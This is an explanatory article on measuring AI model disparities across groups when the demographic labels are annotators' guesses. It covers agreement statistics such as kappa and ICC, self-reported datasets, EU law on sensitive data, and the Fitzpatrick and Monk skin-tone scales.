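# Evaluating model behaviour across groups when group labels are annotator guesses

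## Group labels, disparities and measures of agreement

A disaggregated evaluation is a test of an AI model in which the evaluator measures performance separately for each group of people. The evaluator runs the model on a set of cases, works out an error rate for each group and subtracts one from the other. The difference is the disparity. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, ran such a test on a face detector, a program that draws a box round every face in a photograph. The detector found 76.0% of the female faces and 73.0% of the male ones. It therefore missed 24.0% and 27.0%, a disparity of 3 percentage points to the disadvantage of men. (The paper itself gives the disparity as 0.015, because its authors define the word as the standard deviation of the groups' detection rates. For two groups that is half the difference.)

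The 3-point difference is between faces that one annotator took to be female and faces that the same annotator took to be male. The photographs come from WIDER-FACE, a public collection of pictures of events such as parades, concerts and sports, which has boxes round the faces but no information about anybody's sex or ethnicity. The annotator labelled each face with the sex and ethnicity it appeared to have. Where the annotator could not decide, the team dropped the whole image, which left 16,256 images. Moussi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are based on perceived appearance and ask other researchers to treat them with caution.

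A guessed label is one that an annotator assigns without asking the person. A reference label is one that the evaluator treats as correct, such as a self-report, an instrument reading or an expert's judgement. Which of these sources should define a person's "true" group depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has an example that shows why scores should be split by group. A test set holds 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A model that gets every A case right and every B case wrong scores 90% overall, which hides a disparity of 100 percentage points between the groups. Wrong group labels can also hide part of a disparity. If an annotator had put ten of the A cases in group B by mistake, B's measured accuracy would be 50% instead of zero.

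### Where the guesses come from, and why nobody asked

*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, by Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, lists four sources of group labels for images: people's own reports, third-party annotators, captions, and other models. Self-reports are scarce and expensive to collect, and the datasets that include them tend to consist of clean, posed images, unlike those a model processes in use.

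Most evaluators reuse an old dataset or scrape a new one from the web, as Gender Shades, the best-known evaluation of this type, did with portraits from parliamentary websites. Barocas and colleagues point out that such data rarely include a way to contact the people shown, so evaluators usually cannot ask them for their group or their consent. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a very large collection of scraped images, holds that pictures can reveal only perceived gender, and it labels only two genders because visual cues are a poor guide to any other.

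Privacy is another obstacle to collecting group labels, and sometimes a good reason not to collect them. Bogen (2024), in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that careless collection of demographic data can add to the surveillance of people who are already marginalised. Guessing people's ethnicities does not remove this concern, because the guesses are still recorded as demographic data.

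In dermatology datasets, the missing group label is usually skin tone. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that outline skin lesions in photographs, estimates each patient's skin tone from the colour of the healthy skin around the lesion. It uses the individual typology angle, a number computed from the skin's lightness and yellowness. The resulting labels are still guesses, because the formula was applied to photographs and no device measured the patient's skin directly.

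Evaluators rely on different clues for speech and text. Bogen describes some who label the apparent traits of unidentified people in audiovisual and written content, and others who test a CV-screening system with fictional names common in different communities. In the second case the name serves as the group label, and it is only as accurate as the evaluator's idea of who has such a name.

Image generators are an unusual case because there is no person to ask. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) points out that people identify their own race and gender, so an evaluator can only approximate how viewers would perceive a generated figure. For *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four annotators recorded the perceived gender and race of figures that two commercial generators had drawn for prompts about nurses, chief executives and other occupations. *BiasIG* (2026) had ten annotators label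 1,000 generated images, called the result "ground truth", and used it to grade automatic labelling models. The best model scored 98.6% on race, which measures how often it matched the annotators' impressions. A score for generated faces could hardly measure anything else, but it would be a mistake to read it as accuracy about race in the ordinary sense.

### The table of true against guessed group

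Suppose an evaluator does have reference labels for 100 photographs, 20 of people in group A and 80 of people in group B, and compares them with an annotator's guesses. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Guessed A | Guessed B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label A | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Reference label B | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The rows give the annotator's error rates. The annotator recognised 16 of the 20 members of A, a sensitivity of 80%, and correctly left out 72 of the 80 people outside A, a specificity of 90%. With only two groups, the specificity for A is also the sensitivity for B.

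The columns instead show how likely a person is to belong to a group given their label, which is what matters to someone with a finished dataset. The positive predictive value, the share of people labelled A who belong to A, is 16 out of 24, or 67%. The negative predictive value, the share of people labelled B who are outside A, is 72 out of 76, or 95%.

The annotator was right about 88 of 100 people, yet a third of the people in the "A" column belong to B. Any error rate the evaluator computes for that column mixes the model's errors on the two groups. This happens because B is four times the size of A, so even the small share of B that was mislabelled (8 of 80) is large compared with the 20 people in A. If the set had held 50 people from each group, the same sensitivity and specificity would have put 40 members of A and 5 of B in the column, and the predictive value would have been 89%.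 An evaluator therefore cannot carry a predictive value over from one dataset to another without checking how common the groups are in each.

### Kappa

Filling in that table requires reference labels, which most evaluators don't have. They often have two or more annotators who looked at the same pictures, so they publish how much the annotators agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since two people can make the same mistake, but it is the figure readers will see most often in published evaluations.

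Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two annotators gave the same label, has a known defect: two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values are possible. In an example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), two obstetricians each label 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as "abnormal" or "normal". Both call 6 abnormal and both call 11 normal, so they agree on 17 of 20, or 85%. The first obstetrician calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the second calls 45% abnormal. Two people labelling at random at those rates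 would agree on "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 of the time and on "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 of the time, for a total of 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

In a second version of the example, the doctors still agree on 17 recordings, but all 17 are "normal". The first doctor alone calls two of the others abnormal, and the second doctor alone calls the remaining one abnormal. Raw agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement is now 86% because both doctors say "normal" nearly every time, and kappa falls to about −0.07. The low value is fair, since the doctors never agreed on an abnormal case. Vanbelle and colleagues warn more generally that kappa can be close to 0 at 85% agreement when the cases are much alike.

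*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a study of image generators, shows the same effect. In its gender-bias test, two annotators agreed on 95.6% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.776. These figures imply chance agreement of about 80%, which suggests that one label was much more common than the other. An evaluator who saw only the 95.6% would trust the rarer group's labels more than the evidence supports.

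With more than two annotators, researchers usually report Fleiss' kappa, which averages over all pairs of annotators. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* had four annotators, whose kappa was 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race.

Unweighted kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. That is fine for male and female, but skin-tone scales are ordered, and choosing shade 4 when a colleague chose 5 is a smaller disagreement than choosing 9. Weighted kappa counts disagreements as more serious the further apart the ratings are. Linear weights increase in proportion to the distance, and quadratic weights in proportion to its square. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) compute all three versions for two experts who classified 33 heart-rate recordings as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts agreed on 23 recordings and were one category apart on the other 10. Unweighted kappa is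 0.55, linear 0.66 and quadratic 0.77. All three values come from the same ratings, so a kappa for an ordered scale is hard to interpret without knowing the weights.

### The intraclass correlation

For ratings on an ordered or continuous scale, many papers report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the people rated, as opposed to differences between raters and plain inconsistency. (Quadratic weighted kappa, as Vanbelle and colleagues explain, estimates an ICC once there are more than about 20 cases.)

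Suppose two annotators rate three faces on a ten-shade scale. They give the first face 2 and 3, the second 5 and 5, and the third 9 and 8. The variance between faces is 8.92 and the variance between the two ratings of one face is 0.33, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 8.92 / (8.92 + 0.33), or 0.96. The annotators then rate three more faces and give 4 and 5, 5 and 5, and 6 and 5. They disagree as much as before, by one shade on two of the three faces, but the ICC drops to 0.20 because these faces are nearly alike, with a variance between them of only 0.08.

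A high ICC may depend as much on the choice of faces as on the care of the annotators. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label the same 1,000 people on the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale. On average, two annotators chose the same shade for 38.8% of the people and came within one shade for 88%, and the ICC was 0.939. The annotators could therefore tell light skin from dark very reliably, but their labels are not a reliable way to distinguish shade 5 from shade 6. The ICC was high partly because the sample held 100 people for each shade. The same annotators would have a lower ICC on a dataset where most people fall into three or four neighbouring shades.

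It also matters whether the ICC describes a single rater or the average of several. Averaging cancels part of the raters' individual noise, so the ICC for the average is higher whenever the single-rater ICC is between 0 and 1. If the raters are comparable, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the ICC for the average of k raters as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the single-rater ICC. A medical study of chatbots, *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, reports both for its three raters. For the quality of the answers, the ICC was 0.524 for one rater and 0.768 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. For relevance, the figures were 0.154 and 0.353, so reliability was still poor after averaging.

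The right figure depends on how the evaluator made the final labels. If each label is the average of three ratings, the higher figure is fair. Matias and colleagues had one expert label all 3,564 people in their dataset and used the other two annotators only as a check, so the single-rater figure applies to their labels.

Papers often show the distinction in brackets, as ICC(2,1) or ICC(2,3), where the first number is the statistical model of the raters and the second is how many ratings are averaged. Schumann and colleagues used the one-way model (1) for crowdworkers, because a different handful of them rated each image, and the two-way random model (2) for a panel of photographers who all rated every image. Model 3 also uses the same raters throughout but, as *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* explains, treats them as the only raters of interest, so its results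 do not generalise to other annotators.

### Errors in the group and errors in the answer

In this field, "label error" can mean an error in the group label or in the reference answer against which the evaluator scores the model. In the face-detection test, the group labels are the annotator's "male" and "female", and the reference answers are the boxes that mark where the faces are. A wrong group label counts the model's success or failure on a case towards the wrong group. An error in the reference answer can turn a success into a failure, or the reverse, but the case stays in the same group.

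In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) measured how wrong answers in the test data affect each group's calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They kept a trained model fixed and randomly flipped up to 30% of the answers, leaving the group labels unchanged. In an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the answers changed calibration error by at least 20%, and in every dataset the smallest group's error changed proportionally more than the largest group's. Guessed group labels raise the opposite problem, since the answers may be correct while the groups are uncertain.

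Real datasets can have both faults. In the dermatology work, the groups are based on skin tone estimated from pixels, and the answers are lesion outlines that different specialists drew in different styles, some tight and detailed, some loose. For one experiment, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* deliberately matched the detailed outlines to lighter skin and the loose ones to darker skin, so that errors in the answers correlated with group. Perfect skin-tone labels would not have fixed that evaluation, because the outlines would still have set a different standard for each group.

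## Deciding what the group label should stand for

Suppose a man with one Black and one white parent describes himself as Black, but most strangers take him for white. If an annotator labels his photograph "white", the label matches how others see him but not how he identifies himself. It is also a poor guide to how much light his skin reflects, which an evaluator might also want to know.

Any of these can be a sensible target for a group label. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, quotes Hanna and colleagues' view that race is "not a single variable, but many differing and sometimes competing variables". Wang concludes that evaluators should choose the variable according to the form of discrimination they are studying. This choice also determines what counts as a labelling error.

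| What the label stands for | A question it answers | Reference label | Status of an annotator's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people identify themselves | Does a model misgender the people in its pictures? | The person's own answer | An error whenever it differs from that answer |
| How others perceive a real person | Do hosts turn away some guests more often after seeing a photo and a name? | The impression of the people who decide | A fair measurement, if annotators see what the deciders see |
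| How viewers perceive a generated figure | Whom does an image generator draw as a chief executive? | None beyond viewers' impressions | The quantity itself, sampled from a few viewers |
| A physical property of the skin | Does a sensor fail more often on skin that reflects less light? | An instrument reading | A rough substitute for the reading |

### How people identify themselves

Bogen advises evaluators to first decide whether they are measuring harm to real people, such as an identity check that locks Black users out of a service, or bias in depictions of people, such as image searches for "CEO" that return mostly men. For harm to real people, the group that matters is often the one they would say they belong to.

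An experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, shows why annotators' guesses are not good enough for measuring misgendering. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, ran CLIP on photographs of people who had stated their own pronouns. The model's judgements of gender depended heavily on hairstyle, and it frequently misgendered people who did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he". If an annotator had guessed the gender labels, the same hair might well have misled them too, and the evaluation would then have counted CLIP's wrong answer as correct.

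Self-reports also have weaknesses. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, by Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), compares them with labels from annotators and from statistical models. Self-reports are probably the most accurate of these but also the sparsest, because many people decline to share sensitive details. Annotators can label nearly every row, but much less accurately, and they cannot tell some attributes, such as sexuality, from a face at all. A self-report can also go out of date. Wang points out that a person's gender may change and that race can depend on context, so evaluators may have to ask again.

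### How others perceive them

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse examines whether guests of different races in the United States are equally likely to get a booking. A host who discriminates is reacting to an impression of the guest, so the company measures perceived race. A partner organisation looks at guests' profile photos and first names and records each guest's perceived race. Airbnb tells its users that a specialised team at the company then receives these labels without the photo, the name or anything else that would identify the account. The company also makes the data less detailed until each record matches several others (k-anonymity). It ran simulations to check that it could still detect gaps in booking success.

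Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) reports booking success rates for 2021, meaning the share of attempts that end in a confirmed reservation after the guest clicks "Reserve". Every perceived racial group had a rate above 90%, and the widest gap was between guests perceived as Black and guests perceived as white.

Self-reports would have been the worse label for this purpose, even if every guest had answered truthfully. Suppose 100 guests identify as Black. Hosts perceive 80 of them as Black and confirm 90% of their bookings. They perceive the other 20 as white and confirm 94%, the same rate as for white guests. The gap is 4 percentage points when measured by perceived race but only 3.2 points when measured by self-report, because the 90.8% average for all 100 guests includes the 20 whom hosts treated the same as white guests.

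Andrus and Villeneuve are generally wary of annotators' labels, but accept them for small, high-quality datasets where discrimination is likely to follow perceived gender or race. Even then, an annotator's guess can differ from the perception it is meant to measure. Airbnb wants to know how hosts see a guest, and uses its partner's perception as a stand-in. But a host may also have read the guest's messages and reviews, or may see faces differently from the partner. When Schumann and colleagues showed the same portraits to professional photographers in India and the United States, the two panels differed significantly on a few portraits, for which the photographers in India tended to choose lighter skin shades. Someone who labels perceived group therefore has to specify whose perception the label represents.

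For generated images, what annotators see is nearly the same as what the group label should stand for. Suppose an evaluator requests 100 pictures of a chief executive and asks five viewers what gender they see. If all five see a man in 80 of the pictures, the generator has produced 80 pictures that look like men to those viewers. If three viewers see a woman in another picture and two see a man, the picture is ambiguous and neither answer is wrong. An evaluator who forces that picture into one group loses the information that it is ambiguous. A viewer can still press the wrong key, and five viewers from one country may be a poor sample of the public that will see the pictures.

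### A physical property of the skin

Some systems depend directly on reflected light, such as a phone app that estimates a person's pulse from tiny changes in the light coming off the face. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs part of that light, so the signal from darker skin may be weaker. The evaluator wants to know whether the app's error grows as skin reflects less light. Race is a bad stand-in for reflectance because people who identify as Black, or whom others see as Black, vary widely in how much light their skin reflects. The natural reference label is a reading from an instrument such as a colorimeter, which is held against the skin and supplies its own light.

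An annotator who picks a shade from a photograph is estimating skin tone from an image that also depends on the lighting and camera. Schumann and colleagues warn that formulas applied to pixels, such as the individual typology angle, are also unreliable for everyday photographs because their results change with the scene lighting. In the pulse app, lighting would bias the comparison as well as add noise, because a dim room would make the face look darker in the picture and also weaken the pulse signal. Part of any skin-tone disparity the evaluator found would then be due to the difference between dim and bright rooms.

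"Skin tone" can mean the physical property or the perceived one, and annotators do not always pick the meaning the evaluator had in mind. In a pilot study, Schumann and colleagues found that dermatologists tended to judge the skin that clothing covered, as they would for a patient, while photographers judged the skin in the picture and corrected for the lighting. The researchers wanted labels that matched social perception, so they recruited photographers. A study of a medical sensor might reasonably choose dermatologists instead. Xiang and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by asking each person separately about their natural skin tone and how their skin looked in the photograph.

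Skin tone is not a substitute for ancestry, although evaluators often use it as one. Xiang and colleagues found much larger disparities between groups defined by both attributes than between groups defined by either alone. Part of that increase is expected, because dividing people into more and smaller groups produces more extreme results. Even so, an evaluator who labels only skin tone cannot look for differences by ancestry among people with the same skin tone.

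### The dispute over guessing

Many researchers object to guessing even when it is the only practical way to get a label. Xiang and colleagues argue that guesses about race and gender can entrench stereotypes and psychologically harm people who are mislabelled, and that they undermine the validity of later work. Andrus and Villeneuve add that annotation lets whoever holds the data define people who have no say in it and may not know about it. They also reject the idea that race is a visible attribute. They write that being Black in the United States also means being on the receiving end of generations of oppression, which a label read from a photograph does not capture.

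Fixed categories also leave people out. Wang cites 2023 figures for the United States, where sorting people into Black and white would omit 11% of the population and sorting them into men and women would omit 1–2%. An evaluator might learn something by counting a multiracial person in two racial groups, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful, because that person has said they are neither. Guessing race or age from images can also be inaccurate and harmful, but Wang considers the harms of guessing gender distinct.

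The main reply is that without labels nobody sees the disparity. Andrus and Villeneuve make this case themselves, despite their objections. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for racial data on everyone treated for symptoms, but most state and local authorities frequently left it out. The particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino communities stayed largely hidden until the collection and inference of racial data improved. They describe a similar cycle in automated decision systems, in which a company releases a system, individuals report flagrant discrimination, and the company patches it, while subtler discrimination probably goes unnoticed. Bogen also warns that too much deference to privacy can hold back work against discrimination, but does not think missing data always justifies collecting more.

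This reply is a good argument for having labels, but a weaker one for having annotators guess them. If annotators can choose only "male" or "female", a model could fail non-binary people every time and the evaluation would not show it. The people the objectors worry about would then be harmed by the guessing without benefiting from the measurement.

The objections are much weaker when the label records an impression and the evaluator says so. Project Lighthouse's labels describe how guests appear to someone with a photo and a first name, without claiming to establish who the guests are. Bogen recommends clearly distinguishing perceived from actual characteristics and taking great care with characteristics that "resist observation". An evaluator who follows that advice can defend using guesses about perceived race to study discrimination by hosts. It is much harder to defend putting the same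 guesses in a column headed "race" and using them to study whether a product works for its Black users.

### Asking people instead

An alternative is to pay people for pictures of themselves and ask them which groups they belong to. Meta did this for Casual Conversations v2. *The Casual Conversations V2 Dataset* (Porgali et al., 2023) describes 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. Participants reported their own age, gender, language or dialect, disability status, location and physical attributes. Trained annotators still labelled apparent skin tone (on both the Fitzpatrick and the Monk scale), voice timbre, the recording setup and what happened in each second of video.

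The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues built at Sony AI, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The subjects themselves reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, hair and skin tone, and even their pose and surroundings. Annotators supplied only the head pose, the camera distance, and the outlines and points that mark bodies and faces. When the data vendors' checkers disagreed with a subject about something visible, such as apparent eye colour, they could add their own label but not overwrite the subject's, and the dataset includes both.

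Even these self-reports don't record gender identity or race, which many evaluators want. The FHIBE team asked for pronouns because gender identity can be too sensitive to publish, and for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. A disparity between people who reported "she" and people who reported "he" is therefore not quite a disparity between women and men.

Asking people to report their own group is expensive. Xiang and colleagues bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and discarded nearly two-thirds of them, mostly because of poor quality, faulty consent or copyright forms, or signs of fraud. Checking, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was roughly $74 per image kept, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time. The final dataset is still small for fine comparisons.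 When the team divided the images by age group, pronoun, ancestry subregion and skin tone, the median group had nine images, so one more mistake by the model would raise that group's error rate by 11 percentage points.

The pictures are also easier than those a model has to process in use. People in Casual Conversations v2 mostly sit indoors and face the camera, with only their head and shoulders in view. FHIBE shows full bodies in varied settings, but its subjects tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Casual Conversations v2 gets 42 and FHIBE gets 70 on the Vendi score, which measures how varied a set of images is. COCO and FACET, two widely used collections assembled without the subjects' consent, get 86 and 94. Many models did better on FHIBE than on such collections.

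An easier test set can change the direction of a disparity as well as the error rates. Models that find people in photographs were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on FACET. The FHIBE team's analysis suggested that this reversal came from the pictures rather than from FACET's labels, which annotators assigned. Accuracy depended partly on how much of the body was visible, and for one detector the skin-tone difference was no longer significant among FHIBE images that showed most of the body. Even with accurate group labels, a test on unrepresentative pictures can therefore be as misleading as a test on realistic pictures with doubtful labels.

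People paid to answer may also lie. Vendors offered more money for hard-to-recruit groups, which gave people a reason to misrepresent themselves or submit someone else's photographs. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images from 1,718 supposed subjects, then searched the web for a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 and found 14 (3.5%). The excluded images more often showed older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so false self-reports were probably more common in some groups than in others.

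### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include data about racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. A recorded guess at an identifiable person's ethnicity very likely counts as special category data, since the rule does not depend on who supplied the label. Explicit consent is one exception, and Xiang and colleagues designed FHIBE's consent forms to comply with the GDPR. Subjects can withdraw their images at any time and keep the payment. An evaluator using scraped photographs has no consent to rely on and needs a different exception.

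Since July 2026 the EU's AI Act has offered a broader one for bias testing. The original Act let only the providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, process sensitive data for this purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that provision and inserted a new Article 4a. It extends the permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, where the suspected bias is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

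- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
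- its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have served.

According to the National Law Review, Europe's data protection authorities had asked for limits of this sort in January 2026, recommending that such testing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

Under these conditions, an organisation that could test its CV-screening model with fictional names may have to do so before it labels any real applicants. On a plain reading, the ban on access by other parties rules out publishing the labelled test set, and it may also rule out sending the photographs to an outside annotation company. The duty to delete means nobody can check the labels later. Consent therefore remains the safer basis for a dataset meant for other researchers.

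Article 4a permits bias testing without requiring it. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias in their data. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that duty applies from December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The law firm noted in July 2026 that a separate proposal to change the EU's data and privacy rules was still going through the legislature.

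Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial features, to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so an evaluator may still be able to use a model to label a test set by apparent race. However, it is hard to show that images of faces scraped from the web were acquired lawfully.

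## Choosing a skin-tone measure: Fitzpatrick, Monk or an instrument

An evaluator can group people by skin tone using a questionnaire about sunburn, a chart of shades or an instrument that measures colour, and the choice affects who falls into each group. Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, classified the same 789 adults in several ways. They counted 26% as dark when observers judged Fitzpatrick type by eye, 16% with the Monk scale and 14% with an instrument. A model's error rate for "people with dark skin" would be based on nearly twice as many people with the Fitzpatrick judgements as with the instrument, and many of the extra people would have lighter skin.

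### How a sunburn questionnaire became a colour chart

Thomas Fitzpatrick, an American dermatologist, introduced his scale in 1975 to help doctors set doses of ultraviolet light for treating dermatitis and other skin disorders. A patient who burns easily needs a smaller dose. The scale originally had four types, all meant for people with white skin. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) report in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* that types V and VI, for people with darker skin, were added in 1988.

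| Fitzpatrick type | Reaction to the sun |
|---|---|
| I | Always burns, does not tan |
| II | Burns easily, tans poorly |
| III | Burns at first, then tans |
| IV | Burns a little, tans easily |
| V | Rarely burns, tans darkly |
| VI | Never burns, always tans darkly |

The Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to the sun, but not how light it is before exposure. Patients originally placed themselves on the scale by answering questions, though in later studies doctors sometimes estimated the type after examining the patient.

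Gender Shades introduced the Fitzpatrick scale to the evaluation of algorithms in 2018, using it to sort portraits into lighter and darker skin. Other researchers then applied it to face recognition and to how well self-driving cars detect pedestrians, and some proposed it as a standard way to document how well any machine-learning model works. Howard and colleagues point out that in Gender Shades and at least two of the later evaluations, raters assigned the types from photographs. The raters did not examine the people or ask them about sunburn, so they were matching colours to categories that Fitzpatrick had defined by burning and tanning.

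People are not very good at guessing from a picture how someone's skin burns. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, recruited 64 patients at a New York cancer centre, with ten to twelve in each Fitzpatrick type. The patients described how they would burn and tan in an hour outdoors without sunscreen, and their dermatologists used the answers to assign types. Then 1,327 users of a phone app that runs labelling contests, about a third of them medical students, guessed the types from close-up images of the patients' skin lesions. The crowd's label matched the dermatologist's 55.8% of the time. Agreement was highest at the ends of the scale (79.6% for type VI and 74.2% for type I) and lowest for type IV (36.1%).

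### Fitzpatrick type against measured lightness

Even a Fitzpatrick type from the proper questionnaire is a poor guide to skin colour. Howard and colleagues studied 181 people who identified as Black or African-American and 164 who identified as White at a Maryland test facility that works for the US Department of Homeland Security. Each person picked the description that best matched their skin's reaction to the sun, and staff measured the lightness of both cheeks with a hand-held colorimeter.

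Fitzpatrick type accounted for 48% of the variation in measured lightness. Self-reported race accounted for 72%, and the two together for 77%. Most of the link between type and lightness came from racial differences in which type people chose. Black participants most often chose type VI and White participants type III, but among people of the same race, lightness hardly changed from one type to the next. An evaluator who splits a test set by Fitzpatrick type may therefore be splitting it largely by race, and could mistake a racial disparity that has another cause for an effect of skin tone.

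This result does not make race a good measure of skin tone. The sample contained only Black and White people, whose average lightness differs widely, so a two-way split by race was bound to predict lightness well. Including South Asian or Latino participants would have added lightness values between those of the two groups. In Lipnick and colleagues' larger and more mixed sample, every US racial category covered a wide range of measured skin colour.

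Howard and colleagues also tested whether an evaluator could skip the instrument and read lightness from photographs. They averaged the colour of the facial skin in each picture and compared the result with the colorimeter reading. For pictures from various cameras and dates, the correlation was 0.45. Pictures of the same person differed by an average of 38 or 39 points on a 0-to-100 lightness scale, about three times the 13-point gap between the average Black and the average White participant. When the researchers adjusted for the camera and used only pictures from one day, the correlation rose to 0.78. It reached 0.92 for portraits that a trained operator took with one camera against a grey background, which the researchers used to correct the brightness of each picture.

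The 0.45 is probably generous for pictures scraped from the web. It comes from pictures taken in one building with standard office lighting, and differences between cameras caused much of the error. Scraped pictures vary in both camera and lighting. Errors of this size can also mislead an evaluator about causes. In a simulation by the same team, they made race look responsible for differences that skin lightness had produced.

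### The Monk scale

The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten shades, from very light to very dark, and the user picks the one closest to the skin being rated. Ellis Monk, a sociologist, created it with Google to represent more of the world's skin tones than the Fitzpatrick scale does. It is meant for labelling images and for use in person. It is free, though printed copies need accurate colours. Because the scale records how skin looks, an annotator who has only a photograph can try to use it as intended.

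According to Weir and colleagues, nobody has publicly explained how the designers of the Monk scale chose its ten shades or how far apart they placed them. The published validation tested whether people from several ethnic groups felt that the scale included them, but did not compare the shades with instrument readings. An evaluator who reports an average shade, or says that a model's error rate rises by one percentage point per shade, assumes that the step from shade 3 to shade 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. Without an account of the spacing, it is safer to treat the shades only as ranks.

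People use the Monk scale consistently. Weir and colleagues had two raters independently judge the colour of 1,329 patches of skin on their 64 patients, under fixed lighting. About half of the patches had a lesion. Linear weighted kappa for the Monk scale was 0.75 overall and 0.80 on the abdomen, forearm and inner upper arm. The raters agreed much less when they used Pantone's SkinTone Guide, a 138-swatch chart from the cosmetics industry, with a kappa of 0.45 for how dark the skin was and 0.37 for its undertone. A finer chart helps little if people cannot tell neighbouring swatches apart. However, both raters worked in one clinic, and Weir and colleagues caution that culture affects which shade people choose.

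Untrained people can also apply the Monk scale to themselves. Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues, in *Raising the standard for skin tone labels*, a 2026 conference poster, compared the self-ratings of 517 adults at dermatology clinics in Rotterdam with those of trained investigators. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.91 for the Monk scale and 0.76 for Fitzpatrick. (The 0.91 is not directly comparable with the 0.75 from New York, which used linear weights.)

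Consistent labels can still cover overlapping ranges of colour. If the Monk shades were distinct in colour, the colorimeter readings for shade 5 would lie close together and apart from those for shades 4 and 6. Weir and colleagues tested for this separation on 501 patches of lesion-free skin, using two indices. The silhouette index compares each reading's distance from its own category with its distance from the nearest other category. It is 1 for perfectly separate categories, but it was close to 0 for the Monk, Fitzpatrick and Pantone scales, so a typical reading was about as near to a neighbouring category as to its own. On the Davies-Bouldin index, where lower scores mean better separation, the Monk scale scored 2.70, Pantone 7.59 and Fitzpatrick 10.59.

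The overall comparison is a little unfair to Fitzpatrick because each patient has one Fitzpatrick type for the whole body, while the raters chose a Monk shade for each patch. Only the Monk label could reflect the difference between a tanned forehead and a pale inner arm. But Fitzpatrick also came last on the Davies-Bouldin index at most body sites when each site was analysed separately. The Monk scale describes colour better than Fitzpatrick, though a single shade still covers a broad range of colours.

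### Colorimeters and the individual typology angle

Because a colorimeter supplies its own light, the lighting in the room hardly matters. It reports the colour of a small patch of skin as three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The second number, a*, runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The individual typology angle (ITA) combines lightness and yellowness:

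ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

For skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 18, the fraction is 15 / 18, or 0.83, and the ITA is the angle with that tangent, 39.8 degrees. If a dim photograph of the same skin gave an L* of 55 and the same b*, the fraction would be 5 / 18 and the ITA only 15.5 degrees. Researchers often sort the angles into six classes, and this error would move the person from "intermediate" to "tan".

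| Class | ITA |
|---|---|
| Very light | above 55° |
| Light | 41° to 55° |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° |
| Tan | 10° to 28° |
| Brown | −30° to 10° |
| Dark | below −30° |

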